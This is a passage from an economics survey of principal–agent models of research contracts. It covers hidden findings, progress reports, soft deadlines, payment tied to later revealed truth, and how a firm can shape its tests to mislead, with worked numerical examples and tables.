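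The principal stops after three periods without a finding, half the efficient number. A fourth period would add 0.19 to the total surplus, but she would have to raise the bonus to 4.78 in every period, and the agent's expected payoff would rise to 1.37.

### Why the agent hides findings but does not fake them

This contract fails if only the agent can see the finding. Suppose the bonus is 4 for an agent who has reported nothing and 2 for one who has reported a finding. An agent with a finding expects to earn 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 from a period of work while hiding it, and 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0 after reporting it. With the example's bonus of 3.68, an agent who obtains a finding in the first period can expect to earn 1.26 by hiding it for the next two periods.

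An agent who fakes a finding gets only the low bonus of 2. He never puts his chance of success above 40%, so that bonus is worth at most 0.8 to him, which is less than the 1 his work costs. He would therefore give up the higher bonus, stop working and earn nothing.

Li shows that if findings come with evidence that the agent cannot forge, the same contract remains optimal and the principal's payoff is unchanged, because an agent who cannot fake a finding can still hide one. In this model, paying someone to check the agent's interim claims would waste the principal's money. There is some evidence that researchers do withhold results. In a survey that Li cites, published in 1997, 19.8% of life-science faculty had delayed publication by more than six months in the previous three years, although some may have had reasons unrelated to their funders.

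### Bonuses that depend only on time

The principal could remove the agent's temptation to hide a finding by paying the same bonus whether or not he reports one. In the example, she could offer 3.68 for a success in any of the first three periods and 2 after that. The agent would then have no reason to lie, but his expected payoff would rise to 0.677.

That is more than he needs. An agent who obtains a finding in the first period can now look forward to two periods of work at a generous bonus with a good chance of success. The prospect of a finding is itself a reason to work, which Li calls the learning incentive, and it allows the principal to lower the early bonuses until the agent is only just willing to work in each period. The result is the optimal contract:

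| Contract | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | From period 4 | Agent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public findings | 3.68, or 2 after a finding | 3.68, or 2 after a finding | 3.68, or 2 after a finding | 2, only after a finding | 0.616 |
| Same bonuses with or without a report | 3.68 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 2 | 0.677 |
| Optimal contract for private findings | 3.57 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 2 | 0.618 |

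The principal announces these bonuses at the start and never needs to ask for a report. In the first three periods, the research stage, the agent works whether or not he has a finding. The development stage follows, with a bonus of 2. An agent who still has no finding puts his chance of success at 0.21, so the bonus is worth only 0.42 to him and he stops. An agent with a finding is willing to continue until he succeeds. The finding therefore determines how long the project lasts, even if the agent never mentions it.

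The bonuses rise during the research stage because the learning incentive weakens. Let F_t be what a finding in period t is worth to the agent, P the chance of success that he sees in that period, and Q the chance that he gets a finding but no success. If he puts off his work by one period, a finding will be worth F_(t+1) to him instead of F_t. This gives him a reason to work now, so today's bonus can be lower than tomorrow's by

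b_(t+1) − b_t = (Q/P)·(F_t − F_(t+1)).

In the example, a finding is worth 1.23 in the first period, 0.84 in the second and nothing in the third, when no generous bonuses remain. Under the formula, the second bonus is 0.074 below the third, and the first is 0.036 below the second. With discounting, the bonuses also rise for the more familiar reason that the agent grows more pessimistic and putting off work becomes less attractive.

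Li proves that a contract of this kind is optimal for any values that satisfy the model's assumptions. Some contracts that use reports do equally well. In the example, the principal could pay about 0.19 for a finding reported in the first period and spread smaller bonuses over the following periods. If reporting had even a small cost, she would prefer the posted bonuses.

### Why reports are worth nothing to the principal

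When only the agent can see the interim findings, the principal can do nothing useful with the agent's reports. The argument for this has two parts.

In the first part, Li shows that the principal wants to pay as little as possible after a report. Suppose she lowers the agent's expected payoff after he reports a finding in the second period by 1. An honest agent who reaches that period without a finding has a 3% chance of getting a finding but no success, so he loses 0.03 on average. Since his chance of success is 34%, she can compensate him by raising the bonus for success by 0.088.

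This change hurts agents who have misbehaved earlier. An agent who idled in the first period is more optimistic than an honest one. Findings come only from good projects, but some successes come from bad ones, so he expects more findings per success and loses 0.002 on balance. An agent who is hiding a finding from the first period loses more. He has a 50% chance of reaching the end of the second period without a success and reporting then, so he loses 0.5 and gains only 0.044 from the higher bonus. Because idling and hiding are now less attractive, the principal can pay less elsewhere. She keeps making this change until an agent who has just obtained a finding is indifferent between reporting and hiding it.

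If the agent is indifferent between reporting a finding and staying silent, both must earn him the same amount. An agent with a finding is certain that the project is good, so the value he puts on the remaining bonuses at any given date doesn't depend on when he obtained the finding. The principal can therefore give him the right amount for a report by letting him keep those bonuses.

### Who loses when findings are private

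In the example, privacy lowers the principal's expected payoff only slightly, from 3.339 to 3.337, and the agent gains the difference. If she had removed the report-dependent pay but kept the bonus at 3.68, she would have lost about thirty times as much.

In general, private findings hurt the principal only if the research stage would last more than two periods with public findings. If it would be shorter, she can offset the value of a first-period finding by lowering the first bonus, at no cost. Private findings also don't hurt her if bad projects can never succeed (p_L = 0). Agents with different beliefs then expect the same number of findings per success, so she cannot deter idling through how she divides pay between findings and successes. Klein's model also assumes that bad projects can never succeed, so it may leave out a loss to the principal that appears when they can.

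The agent can lose too, because the principal may respond to the higher cost of research by cutting it short. In another of Li's examples, p_H = 0.25, q_H = 0.2, π = 8.96 and the initial belief is 0.95, with c and p_L as before. Privacy shortens the research stage from six periods to five and reduces the agent's expected payoff from 0.347 to 0.208. The principal's expected payoff of 4.12 falls by only about 0.004. An agent in this position would like to give up his privacy, but he can't if nobody else can interpret the findings.

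More frequent findings can also hurt both parties, even though they would always help someone who did the research herself. When good projects produce findings more often, a period of work without one is worse news. Shirking avoids that news, so honest work becomes more expensive to motivate. In Li's example, raising q_H from 0.35 to 0.40 leads the principal to shorten the research stage from three periods to two. With private findings, the agent's payoff falls from 0.250 to 0.077 and the principal's from 2.245 to 2.240. The surplus under the efficient plan would have risen slightly.

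### Other kinds of finding

Li's result depends on how conclusive a finding is and how it arises. If bad projects sometimes produce findings too, a finding is encouraging but inconclusive. An agent who has one becomes more pessimistic with each further period without success, so a bonus that covers his cost in one period is too low in the next. The principal has to decide how long the agent should continue after each report, and the agent can combine idling with hiding findings in many ways. Li has no general solution for this case. Posted bonuses can still be optimal, and the most the principal could gain from using reports approaches zero as findings become nearly conclusive.

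A finding may also arrive without work. Li shows that, for a research stage of a given length, the optimal bonuses stay the same, at least among contracts with the same two-stage plan of work. But the learning incentive now works in the opposite direction, because the agent can get a finding while idling, whereas work may bring a success that ends the project before he has one. The principal therefore has to offer higher bonuses than she would if such findings were public. Without discounting, she skips the research stage and waits for the agent to get a finding.

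Bad news is easier to handle. Suppose a finding proves the project bad, and such findings are common enough that their absence is encouraging. An agent who idles is then no more optimistic than an honest one, so the principal can pay just enough to cover the honest agent's expected cost. An agent who gets bad news finds the bonus too low and stops, as the principal wants. The principal gets the entire surplus, just as she would if the agent's findings were public.

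Faking becomes the main problem when a project is worth continuing even if it is known to be bad. With the p_L of the worked example, the principal would have to offer an agent with bad news a bonus of 10 to keep him working, and an agent without bad news would invent some to get that bonus. Li finds that, without discounting, the principal does best to let the agent stop after bad news if the value of success is below a threshold. Above it, she does best to offer the high bonus in every period, whether or not the agent has bad news.

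If the agent can hide a success, rising bonuses also give him a reason to delay announcing it. In the worked example, an agent who succeeded in the first period would wait until the third to announce it and collect 3.68 instead of 3.57. Without discounting, the bonus must therefore never rise. For a research stage of three periods, the principal's best choice is a bonus of about 3.56 in every period, including the development stage. This bonus gives the agent 0.628. An agent with no finding still stops after the third period, because by then he is too pessimistic to work for that bonus. For other values, the principal can do better by keeping the bonus flat during research and lowering it afterwards.

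### When reports and random termination help

Models of projects with several stages lead to a different conclusion about reports. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) studies a project that everyone knows to be good but that takes two steps to complete. Only the agent sees when he finishes the first step, but everyone sees when the project is complete. As in Klein's model, he gets a private benefit from shirking. Green and Taylor mention a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners said they had encountered false reports, most often estimates and status reports.

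A fixed deadline works badly for such a project. If the agent still hasn't finished the first step shortly before the deadline, he has to complete two steps in the remaining time, Δ. His chance of doing so is roughly proportional to Δ², whereas the benefit of idling is proportional to Δ, so when Δ is small enough, he gives up and spends the remaining money on himself. The principal would like to dismiss him at that point, but if she threatened to do so, he would claim to have finished the first step and then idle until the deadline.

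Green and Taylor's solution is a soft deadline. The principal guarantees funding up to a certain date and then asks whether the agent has finished the first step. If he says yes, he gets a short, fixed period in which to complete the project. If he says no, he goes on probation, during which the principal ends the project at random, at a constant rate. If he reports progress while on probation, he gets the same fixed period, starting from his report.

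Suppose each step takes a year of work on average, funding costs 2 a year, the agent's benefit from idling is also 2 a year, and the completed project is worth 30. The principal's best contract then guarantees funding for about 2.7 years. An agent who reports progress gets another 1.25 years. Probation also lasts 1.25 years on average if he makes no progress, so an agent who hasn't finished the first step can get as much idle time by telling the truth as by lying. An agent who has finished it prefers the fixed 1.25 years, because he will probably complete the project in that time and doesn't want to risk cancellation.

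Randomness helps because an agent who finishes the first step during probation still has a full 1.25 years for the second. His chance of completing both steps is about 40%. With a fixed 1.25 years for both steps, his chance would be 36% even if he worked to the end, which he would not do.

Setbacks create a similar problem. *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) models a contractor who can idle and blame the delay on an invented setback, or wait before reporting a real one. The sponsor again uses a soft deadline and a bonus for finishing early. If the contractor reports a setback late in the project, the sponsor uses a lottery to decide whether to cancel the project or give him the minimum extra time needed to finish it. A project can therefore run far over schedule and still be cancelled. In a working-paper version, Feng, Westerfield and colleagues find that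 a sponsor who cannot commit to the lottery gives the contractor more time instead.

It is surprising at first that the principal needs the agent's reports in these two models, while the reports are useless in Li's. A finding affects whether the project should continue in Li's model, whereas in these two it is efficient to continue until the project is complete, whatever the agent privately knows.

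The main reason is what the agent gets from shirking. In the models with several stages, an idle agent profits from every month of funding, so termination is itself a punishment, and the principal can use reports to decide who faces it. In Li's model, the agent gets nothing from an open project unless he works, so ending it only takes away his future bonuses, which the principal could also do by lowering them. Random payments don't help the principal either. Agents who have idled or hidden a finding are more optimistic than an honest agent, so they work whenever he does, and only the average payment matters to them.

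The agent's rent also has different sources in the two models. Green and Taylor note that if their agent bore a cost of effort instead of giving up a private benefit, the principal could achieve the efficient outcome. Li's agent bears a cost of effort but still earns a rent because nobody knows at first whether the project is good. Research often has both features, since a scientist may doubt his hypothesis and also have other uses for the grant. Neither model covers both, so it is unclear whether posted bonuses would still be enough.

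In Green and Taylor's model, the principal gains by making progress reports slightly burdensome to file after the soft deadline. The burden deters every agent who might lie at that point, but an agent who completes the project early never faces it. In Li's model, by contrast, the same small burden would be a reason to stop asking for reports.

Existing funding rules do not settle the matter. Li points out that the US National Institutes of Health uses annual progress reports to decide whether a grant continues, but generally sets each year's amount at the outset. Green and Taylor cite the same agency's vague warnings about late reports as an example of a soft deadline. The agency's grants fit both contracts only loosely, because they cover the costs of research instead of rewarding success.

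### Agents who prefer things as they are

Li's agent hides good news to keep a higher bonus. An agent may also stay silent because a report would end an arrangement he likes. In *Designing Deadlines*, Madsen (2022) considers an expert who wants to stay employed for as long as possible and knows more than his employer about how much work a project needs. The best contract combines a deadline with incentive payments that shrink as the deadline approaches. If the employer can also learn from the project's output, the deadline is strict at the start and becomes more flexible as performance declines.

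In *Screening for Breakthroughs* (Curello and Sinander 2020), an agent discovers a better way of doing things that would benefit the principal at the agent's expense. For example, a manager may notice that someone on her team has acquired a skill that headquarters could use elsewhere. She can prove the discovery whenever she chooses and cannot fake one, but she would rather keep the worker. Curello and Sinander show that the principal should make the agent indifferent at every moment between disclosing the discovery immediately, later or never. The principal in Li's model makes the agent indifferent in the same way about disclosing findings.

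In the simplest version, the agent gets generous terms until a deadline, and poor terms after it if he has disclosed nothing. The principal offers the generous terms early because promising them for later would raise the reward she owes an agent who discloses before then. The result still holds if the agent must work, unobserved, to make the discovery.

Curello and Sinander apply the model to unemployment insurance, since a worker can hide a job offer. Germany and France pay a generous benefit until a deadline and a low one afterwards. In the model, this is close to optimal if the value of extra income to the worker falls slowly as income rises, or if tax revenue matters little compared with the worker's welfare. Otherwise, reducing the benefit gradually, as Italy does, would be better.

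## Paying by the truth that comes out later

Klein and Li tie the agent's pay to successes. If later events show whether the hypothesis was true, and the contract can refer to them, the principal can also pay for a correct "no". *A principal–agent model of sequential testing* (Gerardi and Maestri, 2012) gives the example of a drug company that asks scientists whether a new drug has a side effect. The company will sell the drug either way but wants to warn patients of any risk. The scientists could skip the tests and invent either answer at no cost. But once enough patients have taken the drug, everyone can see whether the answer was right.

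### A single test

Suppose the hypothesis is true with probability 0.6, and a test that always reveals the truth costs the agent 2. The principal sees neither the test nor its result. Once the truth comes out, she pays x for a correct report of "true", y for a correct report of "false", and nothing for a wrong report.

An honest agent expects to earn 0.6x + 0.4y − 2. If he says "true" without testing, he expects 0.6x, so the principal can deter this guess only if 0.4y is at least 2. If he says "false" without testing, he expects 0.4y, so 0.6x must also be at least 2. The lowest payments that meet both conditions are x = 2/0.6 = 3.33 and y = 2/0.4 = 5. The payment for each answer deters the agent from guessing the other, and the less likely answer earns more.

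| What the agent does | Expected pay | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and reports the result | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Says "true" without testing | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Says "false" without testing | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Tests, then says "true" whatever the result | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Tests, then reports the opposite of the result | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The agent keeps a rent of 2 because he could earn that much by guessing. If the principal could see the test result, she would pay 3.33 for proof and nothing otherwise, and the agent would earn no rent. Fines would also remove the rent. If she took 2 off every payment, including those for wrong answers, guessing and honest work would both earn him zero on average.

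The agent here can fake results instantly and at no cost, and in Klein's model no payment would then make him honest. The principal can still afford to induce honesty here because the agent's pay depends on evidence he cannot influence.

### Several tests

Gerardi and Maestri let the agent run one test per period, up to a deadline of T periods. Each test finds proof with probability α if the hypothesis is true, and never if it is false. The agent should report "true" as soon as he has proof, and "false" if he reaches the deadline without any. Commitment and limited liability are as in Klein's model.

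Gerardi and Maestri show that the principal has to rule out only three kinds of cheating: guessing "true" at the start, skipping a single test, and sitting on proof. An agent who has skipped one test is more optimistic than an honest one, so he is keener to run the next, and the principal doesn't have to worry separately about longer spells of idleness. If each test costs c and both parties discount the next period by a factor δ, the cheapest payment for a correct "true" in period t is

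w_t = c/(α·p_t) + c·Σ from k = t+1 to T−1 of δ^(k−t)·(1/p_k − 1),

where periods run from 0 to T−1 and p_t is the belief after t fruitless tests. The first term pays for the current test, and the sum is the procrastination rent. With discounting, the payment rises from period to period, but too slowly to make waiting worthwhile.

An agent who says "false" gets nothing if the hypothesis turns out to be true, even though an honest agent may make this mistake through bad luck. Paying the agent anyway would make idling more attractive.

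For a test that costs 1 and finds proof half of the time, with an initial belief of 0.6 and no discounting, the contract looks like this:

| Tests allowed | Pay for a correct "true" | Pay for a correct "false" | Chance that a true hypothesis gets proved | Expected cost of testing | Agent's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 5.00 | 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 6.00 | 75% | 1.70 | 2.80 |
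| 3 | 7.33 | 7.00 | 88% | 2.25 | 4.40 |

The third test costs 0.55 to run on average, since the agent often has proof by then, but it raises the principal's expected payment by 2.15. She therefore tends to stop testing too early, as in Klein's model. Unlike Green and Taylor's principal, she gains nothing by choosing the length of testing at random.

If she could see the results but not the effort, she would drop the payment for "false", and the rents for one, two and three tests would be 0, 0.4 and 1.6. With three tests, she therefore pays 2.8 of the 4.4 rent to get honest reports.

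A better test doesn't always reduce the rent. With two tests in this example, the rent is 1/α + 0.4/(1 − α), which is 10.4 for α = 0.1, 2.8 for α = 0.5 and 5.1 for α = 0.9. A weak test makes guessing attractive because honest work is hardly more accurate. If the test is very strong, one fruitless run leaves the agent almost sure that the hypothesis is false, so only a very large reward would get him to run a second test. That reward then tempts him to skip the first one.

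An agent who starts out better informed than the principal earns even more. Gerardi and Maestri consider an optimistic and a pessimistic type and find that both gain from keeping their initial belief private. The pessimist gets a larger payment when the hypothesis is false, and the optimist gets larger early payments when it is true. The principal offers the two types different contracts only if their beliefs are far enough apart. In Halac and colleagues' model of hidden ability, by contrast, only the more able agent gains.

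### One final report or several

Without discounting, the payments in the table don't depend on when the agent reports, so the principal could ask for his conclusion at the deadline. Li and Libgober (2023), in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, study when a single final report is enough. Their agent is a forecaster who can freely invent any signal. His reward lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the chance of an endorsement that helps his reputation. The principal has this fixed prize to offer and wants him to work for as long as possible.

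The best reward is difficult to set because it depends on what the agent currently believes. Suppose he has one more test available, which finds proof half of the time if the hypothesis is true, and a correct "false" earns him 1. If he thinks the hypothesis is true with probability 0.6, the test is worth 0.20 to him when a correct "true" earns 0.67, but only 0.10 when it earns 1, because the larger reward also makes guessing "true" without the test more attractive. After a test that finds no proof, his probability falls to 0.43, and the larger reward works better. Another test is then worth 0.21 to him with the larger reward and 0.14 with the smaller one.

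The principal would therefore like to raise the reward for "true" over time, but then the agent could idle, keep quiet and claim the higher reward later. She could instead lower the reward for "false" as that answer becomes more likely, but this would reduce the reward the agent can expect later and weaken his reason to work earlier.

Li and Libgober prove that a single final report, with rewards that never change, gets as much work out of the agent as any other scheme in three cases:

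- The absence of a signal says nothing about the truth.
- Every signal settles the question.
- Only one kind of signal can arrive.

Gerardi and Maestri's tests meet both of the last two conditions. The result holds for any cost of effort and any number of periods.

Interim reports can help when signals are inconclusive and some of them move beliefs in the same direction as the absence of a signal. For example, an analyst checking a company's accounts becomes more confident as he finds nothing wrong, and he may also find a document that is reassuring but not decisive. The principal can then offer terms that get worse over time, so that an agent who stops early can lock in better ones. For an agent who stops without a signal, she first reduces the payment for the outcome that is becoming less likely, and she reduces the payment for the other outcome only after the first has reached zero. Interim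 reports can do better than a single report only when there are more than two periods.

### Choosing what the agent learns

The agent has had only one kind of test so far, but in *Buying Opinions*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) let him design his own investigation. He can choose any distribution of final beliefs that averages to his initial belief, and more informative investigations cost him more. They show that if pay can depend on the true state, the principal can get him to carry out any feasible investigation and report the result honestly. In the standard theory of hidden effort, by contrast, no contract can induce certain levels of effort.

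The construction is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that reaching a belief x from 0.6 costs the agent 20·(x − 0.6)² on average, and the principal wants an investigation that leaves him at 0.3 or 0.9 with equal chances. Its expected cost is 1.8. She draws the tangent to the cost curve at each of the two beliefs and reads off the payments where the tangent meets x = 1 (true) and x = 0 (false):

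| Report | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|
| "My belief is 0.9" | 3.0 | −9.0 |
| "My belief is 0.3" | −6.6 | 5.4 |

The tangent shows the agent's expected pay from a report at each belief he might hold. It touches the cost curve at the intended belief and lies below it everywhere else. The agent therefore breaks even at 0.3 and 0.9, and the principal's expected payment equals the cost of the investigation. The agent would lose money at any other belief, and would lose 1.8 if he guessed without investigating.

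Under limited liability, she has to add 6.6 to both payments he could get if the hypothesis is true and 9 to both if it is false. This doesn't affect his incentives, because he can't influence whether the hypothesis is true. He now gets 9.6 for a correct optimistic report, 14.4 for a correct pessimistic one and nothing otherwise. His expected pay rises to 9.36, which leaves him a rent of 7.56.

If his only choices were this investigation or none, half of each payment would be enough, and the rent would be 2.88. She pays the other half to keep him from learning slightly less than she asked for.

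Whitmeyer and Zhang find that a risk-neutral agent needs no such rent if the penalties can be large enough, if learning is easy enough for him, or if the principal doesn't ask him to learn too much. Risk aversion adds another cost because the agent dislikes having his pay depend on the outcome but will investigate only if it does.

### When the principal sees only a noisy sign

A firm that hires a consultant to predict a product's long-term profits will probably have to pay him before those profits are known, though it may have early sales figures by then. In *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, Xia (2025) studies what the principal can achieve if pay can depend only on noisy signals of the truth like these.

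Xia shows that even with noisy signs of the state, the principal can in principle induce any feasible investigation, as long as different probabilities over the states always lead to different probabilities over the signs. In matrix terms, the table of sign probabilities, with one row for each state, must have full row rank. With two states, any sign that is even slightly more likely under one of them is enough. With three states, the sign must have at least three possible values. If the principal only sees whether sales were high or low, she can't create every incentive needed to make the agent distinguish between good, mediocre and bad products.

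The cost is another matter. In the single-test example, the principal can pay the agent only if the sign agrees with his report. The payments that just deter guessing are:

| What the principal sees later | Pay for "true" if the sign agrees | Pay for "false" if the sign agrees | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 3.33 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| A sign that is right 70% of the time | 9.58 | 11.25 | 7.18 |
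| A sign that is favourable 50% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 20% if it is false | 17.22 | 10.56 | 8.54 |
| A sign that is right 55% of the time | 40.83 | 42.50 | 22.83 |

The test costs the agent only 2 in every row, but the expected payment grows without limit as the sign gets closer to a coin toss.

The two signs in the middle rows come from an example of Xia's. Neither is more informative for every purpose, and a favourable result is slightly stronger evidence with the sign in the third row. Yet the sign that is right 70% of the time is cheaper for motivating an expert, whatever his costs and whatever the principal wants him to learn. When the state and the sign each have two possible values, the comparison depends on the gap between the likelihood ratios of the two results. Under the 70% sign, a favourable result is 2.33 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it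 is false, and an unfavourable one is 0.43 times as likely. The gap is 1.90, compared with 1.88 for the other sign. Dividing the probabilities the other way round gives gaps of 1.90 and 1.20.

Xia also points out that a bonus for good sales gives the consultant no reason to investigate if the bonus is the same whatever he reports. Unlike someone hired to make the product, the consultant doesn't control whether it is good, so only differences in pay between reports can motivate him.

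In *Incentivizing Truth Exploration and Honest Reporting* (Shao and Fang, 2025), the agent's search either succeeds and he learns the truth, or fails and he learns nothing. More effort makes success more likely. If the principal eventually sees the truth, an optimal contract again pays only for correct reports. An agent whose search fails will guess, so the principal also sets the payments to steer him towards the guess that would serve her best.

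Shao and Fang then consider feedback that depends on the report itself, such as the value of a portfolio after an investor has followed her adviser's recommendation. The contract they design here comes close to the best contract that induces honest reports. They also show that the principal's optimal contract can be one that induces honest reports if true and false reports lead to clearly different benefits for her.

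### Waiting for the truth

The principal can often get better evidence of whether the agent succeeded by waiting. Zhao (2021), in *Dynamic Incentive Provision When Evaluation Takes Time*, studies an agent who can claim a success that never happened. The project is known to be feasible, and the principal starts to see evidence of whether it succeeded only after work has stopped. If she paid as soon as he reported a success, he would report one immediately and do no work, so she pays some time after the report. If both were equally patient, she could wait almost indefinitely and get nearly the efficient outcome, but Zhao assumes that the agent is less patient, which makes delay costly. For example, if he discounts at 10% a year and she discounts at 5%, a reward that he values at 1 today costs her 1.28 in present value when she pays it five years later.

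In Zhao's optimal contract, a later report of success brings the agent a larger expected payment and a shorter wait for it. A generous reward for late success also gives him a reason to keep working earlier instead of faking, so it helps the principal more than an equally generous reward for early success. From a certain date, the principal pays him a steady amount for as long as he has reported nothing. This discourages faking, because he would lose the payment by reporting a fake success, but it doesn't motivate work, because he would get it even while idling.

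If outside events can end the project, such as someone proving the method wrong, the agent receives a lump sum when that happens instead of the steady payment. An agent hiding a success could collect the steady payment but not the lump sum. Zhao's reason for paying for failure thus differs from Manso's, which is that failure is evidence that the agent experimented.

In *Only Time Will Tell*, Inderst and Opp use a general model to study how long the principal should wait before paying, weighing the information gained by waiting against the cost of the agent's impatience. If the agent is risk neutral, the principal needs at most two payment dates and rewards only the best possible performance record. This contract resembles Klein's test, which offers a large prize for a rare result, and depends just as heavily on risk neutrality.

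Delaying pay also helps when the agent can produce something real but poor. *Managerial Short-Termism, Turnover Policy, and the Dynamics of Incentives* (Varas, 2018) studies a manager who can finish a project faster by reducing its quality, which the principal can observe only imperfectly. The principal ties pay to long-term results and makes dismissal less likely, in some cases ruling it out. The threat of termination keeps Green and Taylor's agent working, but it would give this manager a reason to finish quickly at the expense of quality. Varas predicts that firms that defer more pay replace their managers less often, and reports that this is consistent with evidence from managers' contracts.

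Deferred pay may be less effective near the end of a career. In *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism*, Marinovic and Varas (2019) model how short-termism changes over a chief executive's tenure and how long pay should be deferred. They cite earlier evidence that chief executives nearing the end of their tenure tend to cut research spending that is profitable but would lower reported earnings.

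### When the truth may never come out

Whitmeyer and Zhang call the principal's situation "hopeless" if the agent is her only source of information. She must pay differently for different reports to make him investigate, but if nothing can contradict him, he will choose the report that pays best. Klein's principal avoids this problem because a false hypothesis makes later successes rarer.

Sometimes the principal learns the truth but can't prove it to a court. A common solution is to tie the agent's pay to her decision. Baseball scouts get a bonus if a player they recommended makes the team, and recruiters often get a share of a hired candidate's salary. Whitmeyer and Zhang show in an example that this arrangement can limit what the agent can be induced to learn and give him larger rents. It can also distort the principal's decision, since she owes the bonus only if she says yes.

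With many projects, the truth comes out only if the project goes ahead. An investor who turns down a start-up on her analyst's advice, for example, may never find out whether he was right. Gerardi and Maestri avoid this complication by assuming that the truth comes out after either decision, which fits a drug that the company will sell in any case.

Suppose the principal in the single-test example drops the project whenever the agent says "false". She then can't check that answer, so she has to pay the same for it whether it is right or wrong. She still has to pay 5 for it, because otherwise he would guess "true". But he can now collect the 5 for certain without testing, so she has to raise the payment for a correct "true" from 3.33 to 8.33. Her expected payment rises from 4 to 7, and the agent's rent rises from 2 to 5.

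She could restore the original terms by going ahead with one in ten of the projects he reports as "false" and paying him 50 if the project fails. A correct "false" would again earn him 5 on average, and a wrong one would earn him nothing. This would work like an audit, but she would have to commit to spending money on projects that an honest agent has just shown to be worthless.

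## Control of the tests, hidden failures and inspection

An agent who runs the experiments can mislead the principal without inventing results. He can pick a test that is unlikely to fail, stop when the results look favorable, or report only the tests that worked. If a hypothesis is false and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, an agent who privately runs 14 independent tests has a 51% chance (1 − 0.95^14) of getting at least one "success" to report.

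The damage depends on what the principal believes about the tests she didn't see. Suppose she initially thinks the hypothesis has a 0.6 probability of being true, and a test detects a true hypothesis 80% of the time. If she thinks the agent ran only one test, a success raises that probability to 0.96. If she knows he would have run up to 14 tests to get a success, the same result raises it only to 0.75. The success is genuine either way, so she would find nothing wrong if she inspected the data behind it.

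### Tests that are unlikely to fail

Even a single test whose result both parties see can mislead the principal if the agent designs it. *Moral Hazard in Experiment Design* (Bolton, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies an entrepreneur who tests a new technology with money from an investor, who then decides whether to pay for full development. She sees whether the technology passes, but she can't judge how demanding the test was. The entrepreneur knows no more than she does about the technology's prospects, and he doesn't idle or divert money. But he enjoys working on the venture, and she bears the cost.

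Let a be the chance that a workable technology passes the test, and b the chance that an unworkable one fails it. If the technology works with probability p0, a working product is worth V, development costs K and the test costs C, the investor's expected profit is

p0·a·V − [p0·a + (1 − p0)(1 − b)]·K − C.

She wants both a and b to be as high as possible. The entrepreneur wants the technology to pass, so he also chooses the highest a, but the lowest b.

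Suppose that p0 = 0.6, V = 10, K = 6.5 and C = 0.5. Development without a test would lose money. The entrepreneur can set a as high as 0.9, and b anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9:

| Test | Chance of passing | Chance that a technology works if it passes | Investor's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding (b = 0.9) | 58% | 93% | 1.13 |
| Lenient (b = 0.4) | 78% | 69% | −0.17 |

The investor expects the entrepreneur to choose the lenient test, so she refuses to fund any test. Both would be better off with the demanding one, but he cannot commit to it.

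A share in the venture doesn't change the entrepreneur's choice, because it only makes him keener for workable technologies to pass, which he already wanted. He still loses nothing when an unworkable one passes, while the investor loses 6.5. Bolton and colleagues find that shares can help only when the changes that make a test better at passing workable technologies also make it better at failing unworkable ones. A sharper camera, for example, might make it easier both to confirm a real chemical reaction and to rule out a false one. A higher temperature might instead make both workable and unworkable technologies more likely to pass, and the entrepreneur would then choose the highest temperature, whatever his share.

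The investor can also pay the entrepreneur when a test fails. If developing the venture gives him a private benefit of 0.5, a payment of 0.5 for failure leaves him indifferent between passing and failing, so he is willing to design the demanding test. The payment costs the investor 0.21 on average and leaves her with a profit of 0.92. Unlike Manso's principal, she pays for failure to compensate the entrepreneur for losing a project he enjoys.

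However, the amount has to be exactly right. If she pays less, he still prefers to pass, and if she pays more, he prefers to fail and will design a test that good technologies fail too. The model's formulas suggest that giving him a small share of the venture would leave her more room for error. With a 2% share, he would want workable technologies to pass, and any payment between 0.5 and 0.7 would lead him to choose the most accurate test. At a payment of 0.6, she would keep 0.77.

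Someone with the right expertise could instead check the test's design. Bolton and colleagues suggest universities, which deal with investors repeatedly and have a reputation to protect. In the example, the investor would break even as long as the university ruled out tests that catch fewer than about 47% of unworkable technologies. But lenient tests are not always bad for society. If many projects rely on the same component and no technology can pass unless that component works, even a false positive gives the other projects useful information.

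Bolton and colleagues cite a 2004 study of drug trials by Guedj and Scharfstein as evidence that fits their model. Start-ups were more likely than mature firms to move a drug from the first phase of trials to the second, but their drugs then had weaker results and were less likely to reach the third phase or win approval. Lenient early tests would produce this pattern, but a start-up's reluctance to drop its only drug would also produce it, even if its tests were as demanding as a mature firm's.

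### When it helps not to see the tests

A principal who worries about hidden failures might insist on seeing every test. Drug regulation has moved in this direction. After critics accused companies such as GlaxoSmithKline and Roche of withholding trial data, several companies promised to register their trials and publish the outcomes. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) shows that this disclosure can leave both sides worse off, because a company that must publish every result may run fewer tests.

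In the model, a regulator decides whether a product stays on the market, and a company can test it at no cost until a deadline. Both want to keep a safe product and withdraw an unsafe one, but the company tolerates more risk. Suppose the regulator wants to keep the product only if the probability that it is safe is at least 0.5, while the company's threshold is 0.2. This probability starts at 0.6, and the deadline is two years away. Testing proves a safe product safe at a rate of 1 a year and an unsafe one unsafe at a rate of 0.5 a year, so the longer testing goes without proof of either kind, the less likely the product is to be safe.

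After 0.81 years without proof, the probability has fallen to 0.5. If the tests are public, the company stops at this point. It would also want to withdraw an unsafe product, so it would benefit from learning whether the product is unsafe. But if it continued to the deadline without finding proof, the probability would fall to 0.36, and the regulator would withdraw a product that the company still wanted to keep. For any company with a threshold below about 0.23, this risk outweighs the benefit of further tests.

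If the tests are private, the company continues for the full two years and discloses what it found only if it has proof that the product is unsafe. When it discloses nothing, the regulator can infer that it found no such proof. This puts the probability that the product is safe at 0.80, and she lets it stay on the market. The outcomes are:

| Who sees the tests | Company's threshold | Safe products kept | Unsafe products withdrawn | Correct decisions |
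|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company and regulator | 0.2 | 100% | 33% | 73% |
| Company only | 0.2 or 0.3 | 100% | 63% | 85% |
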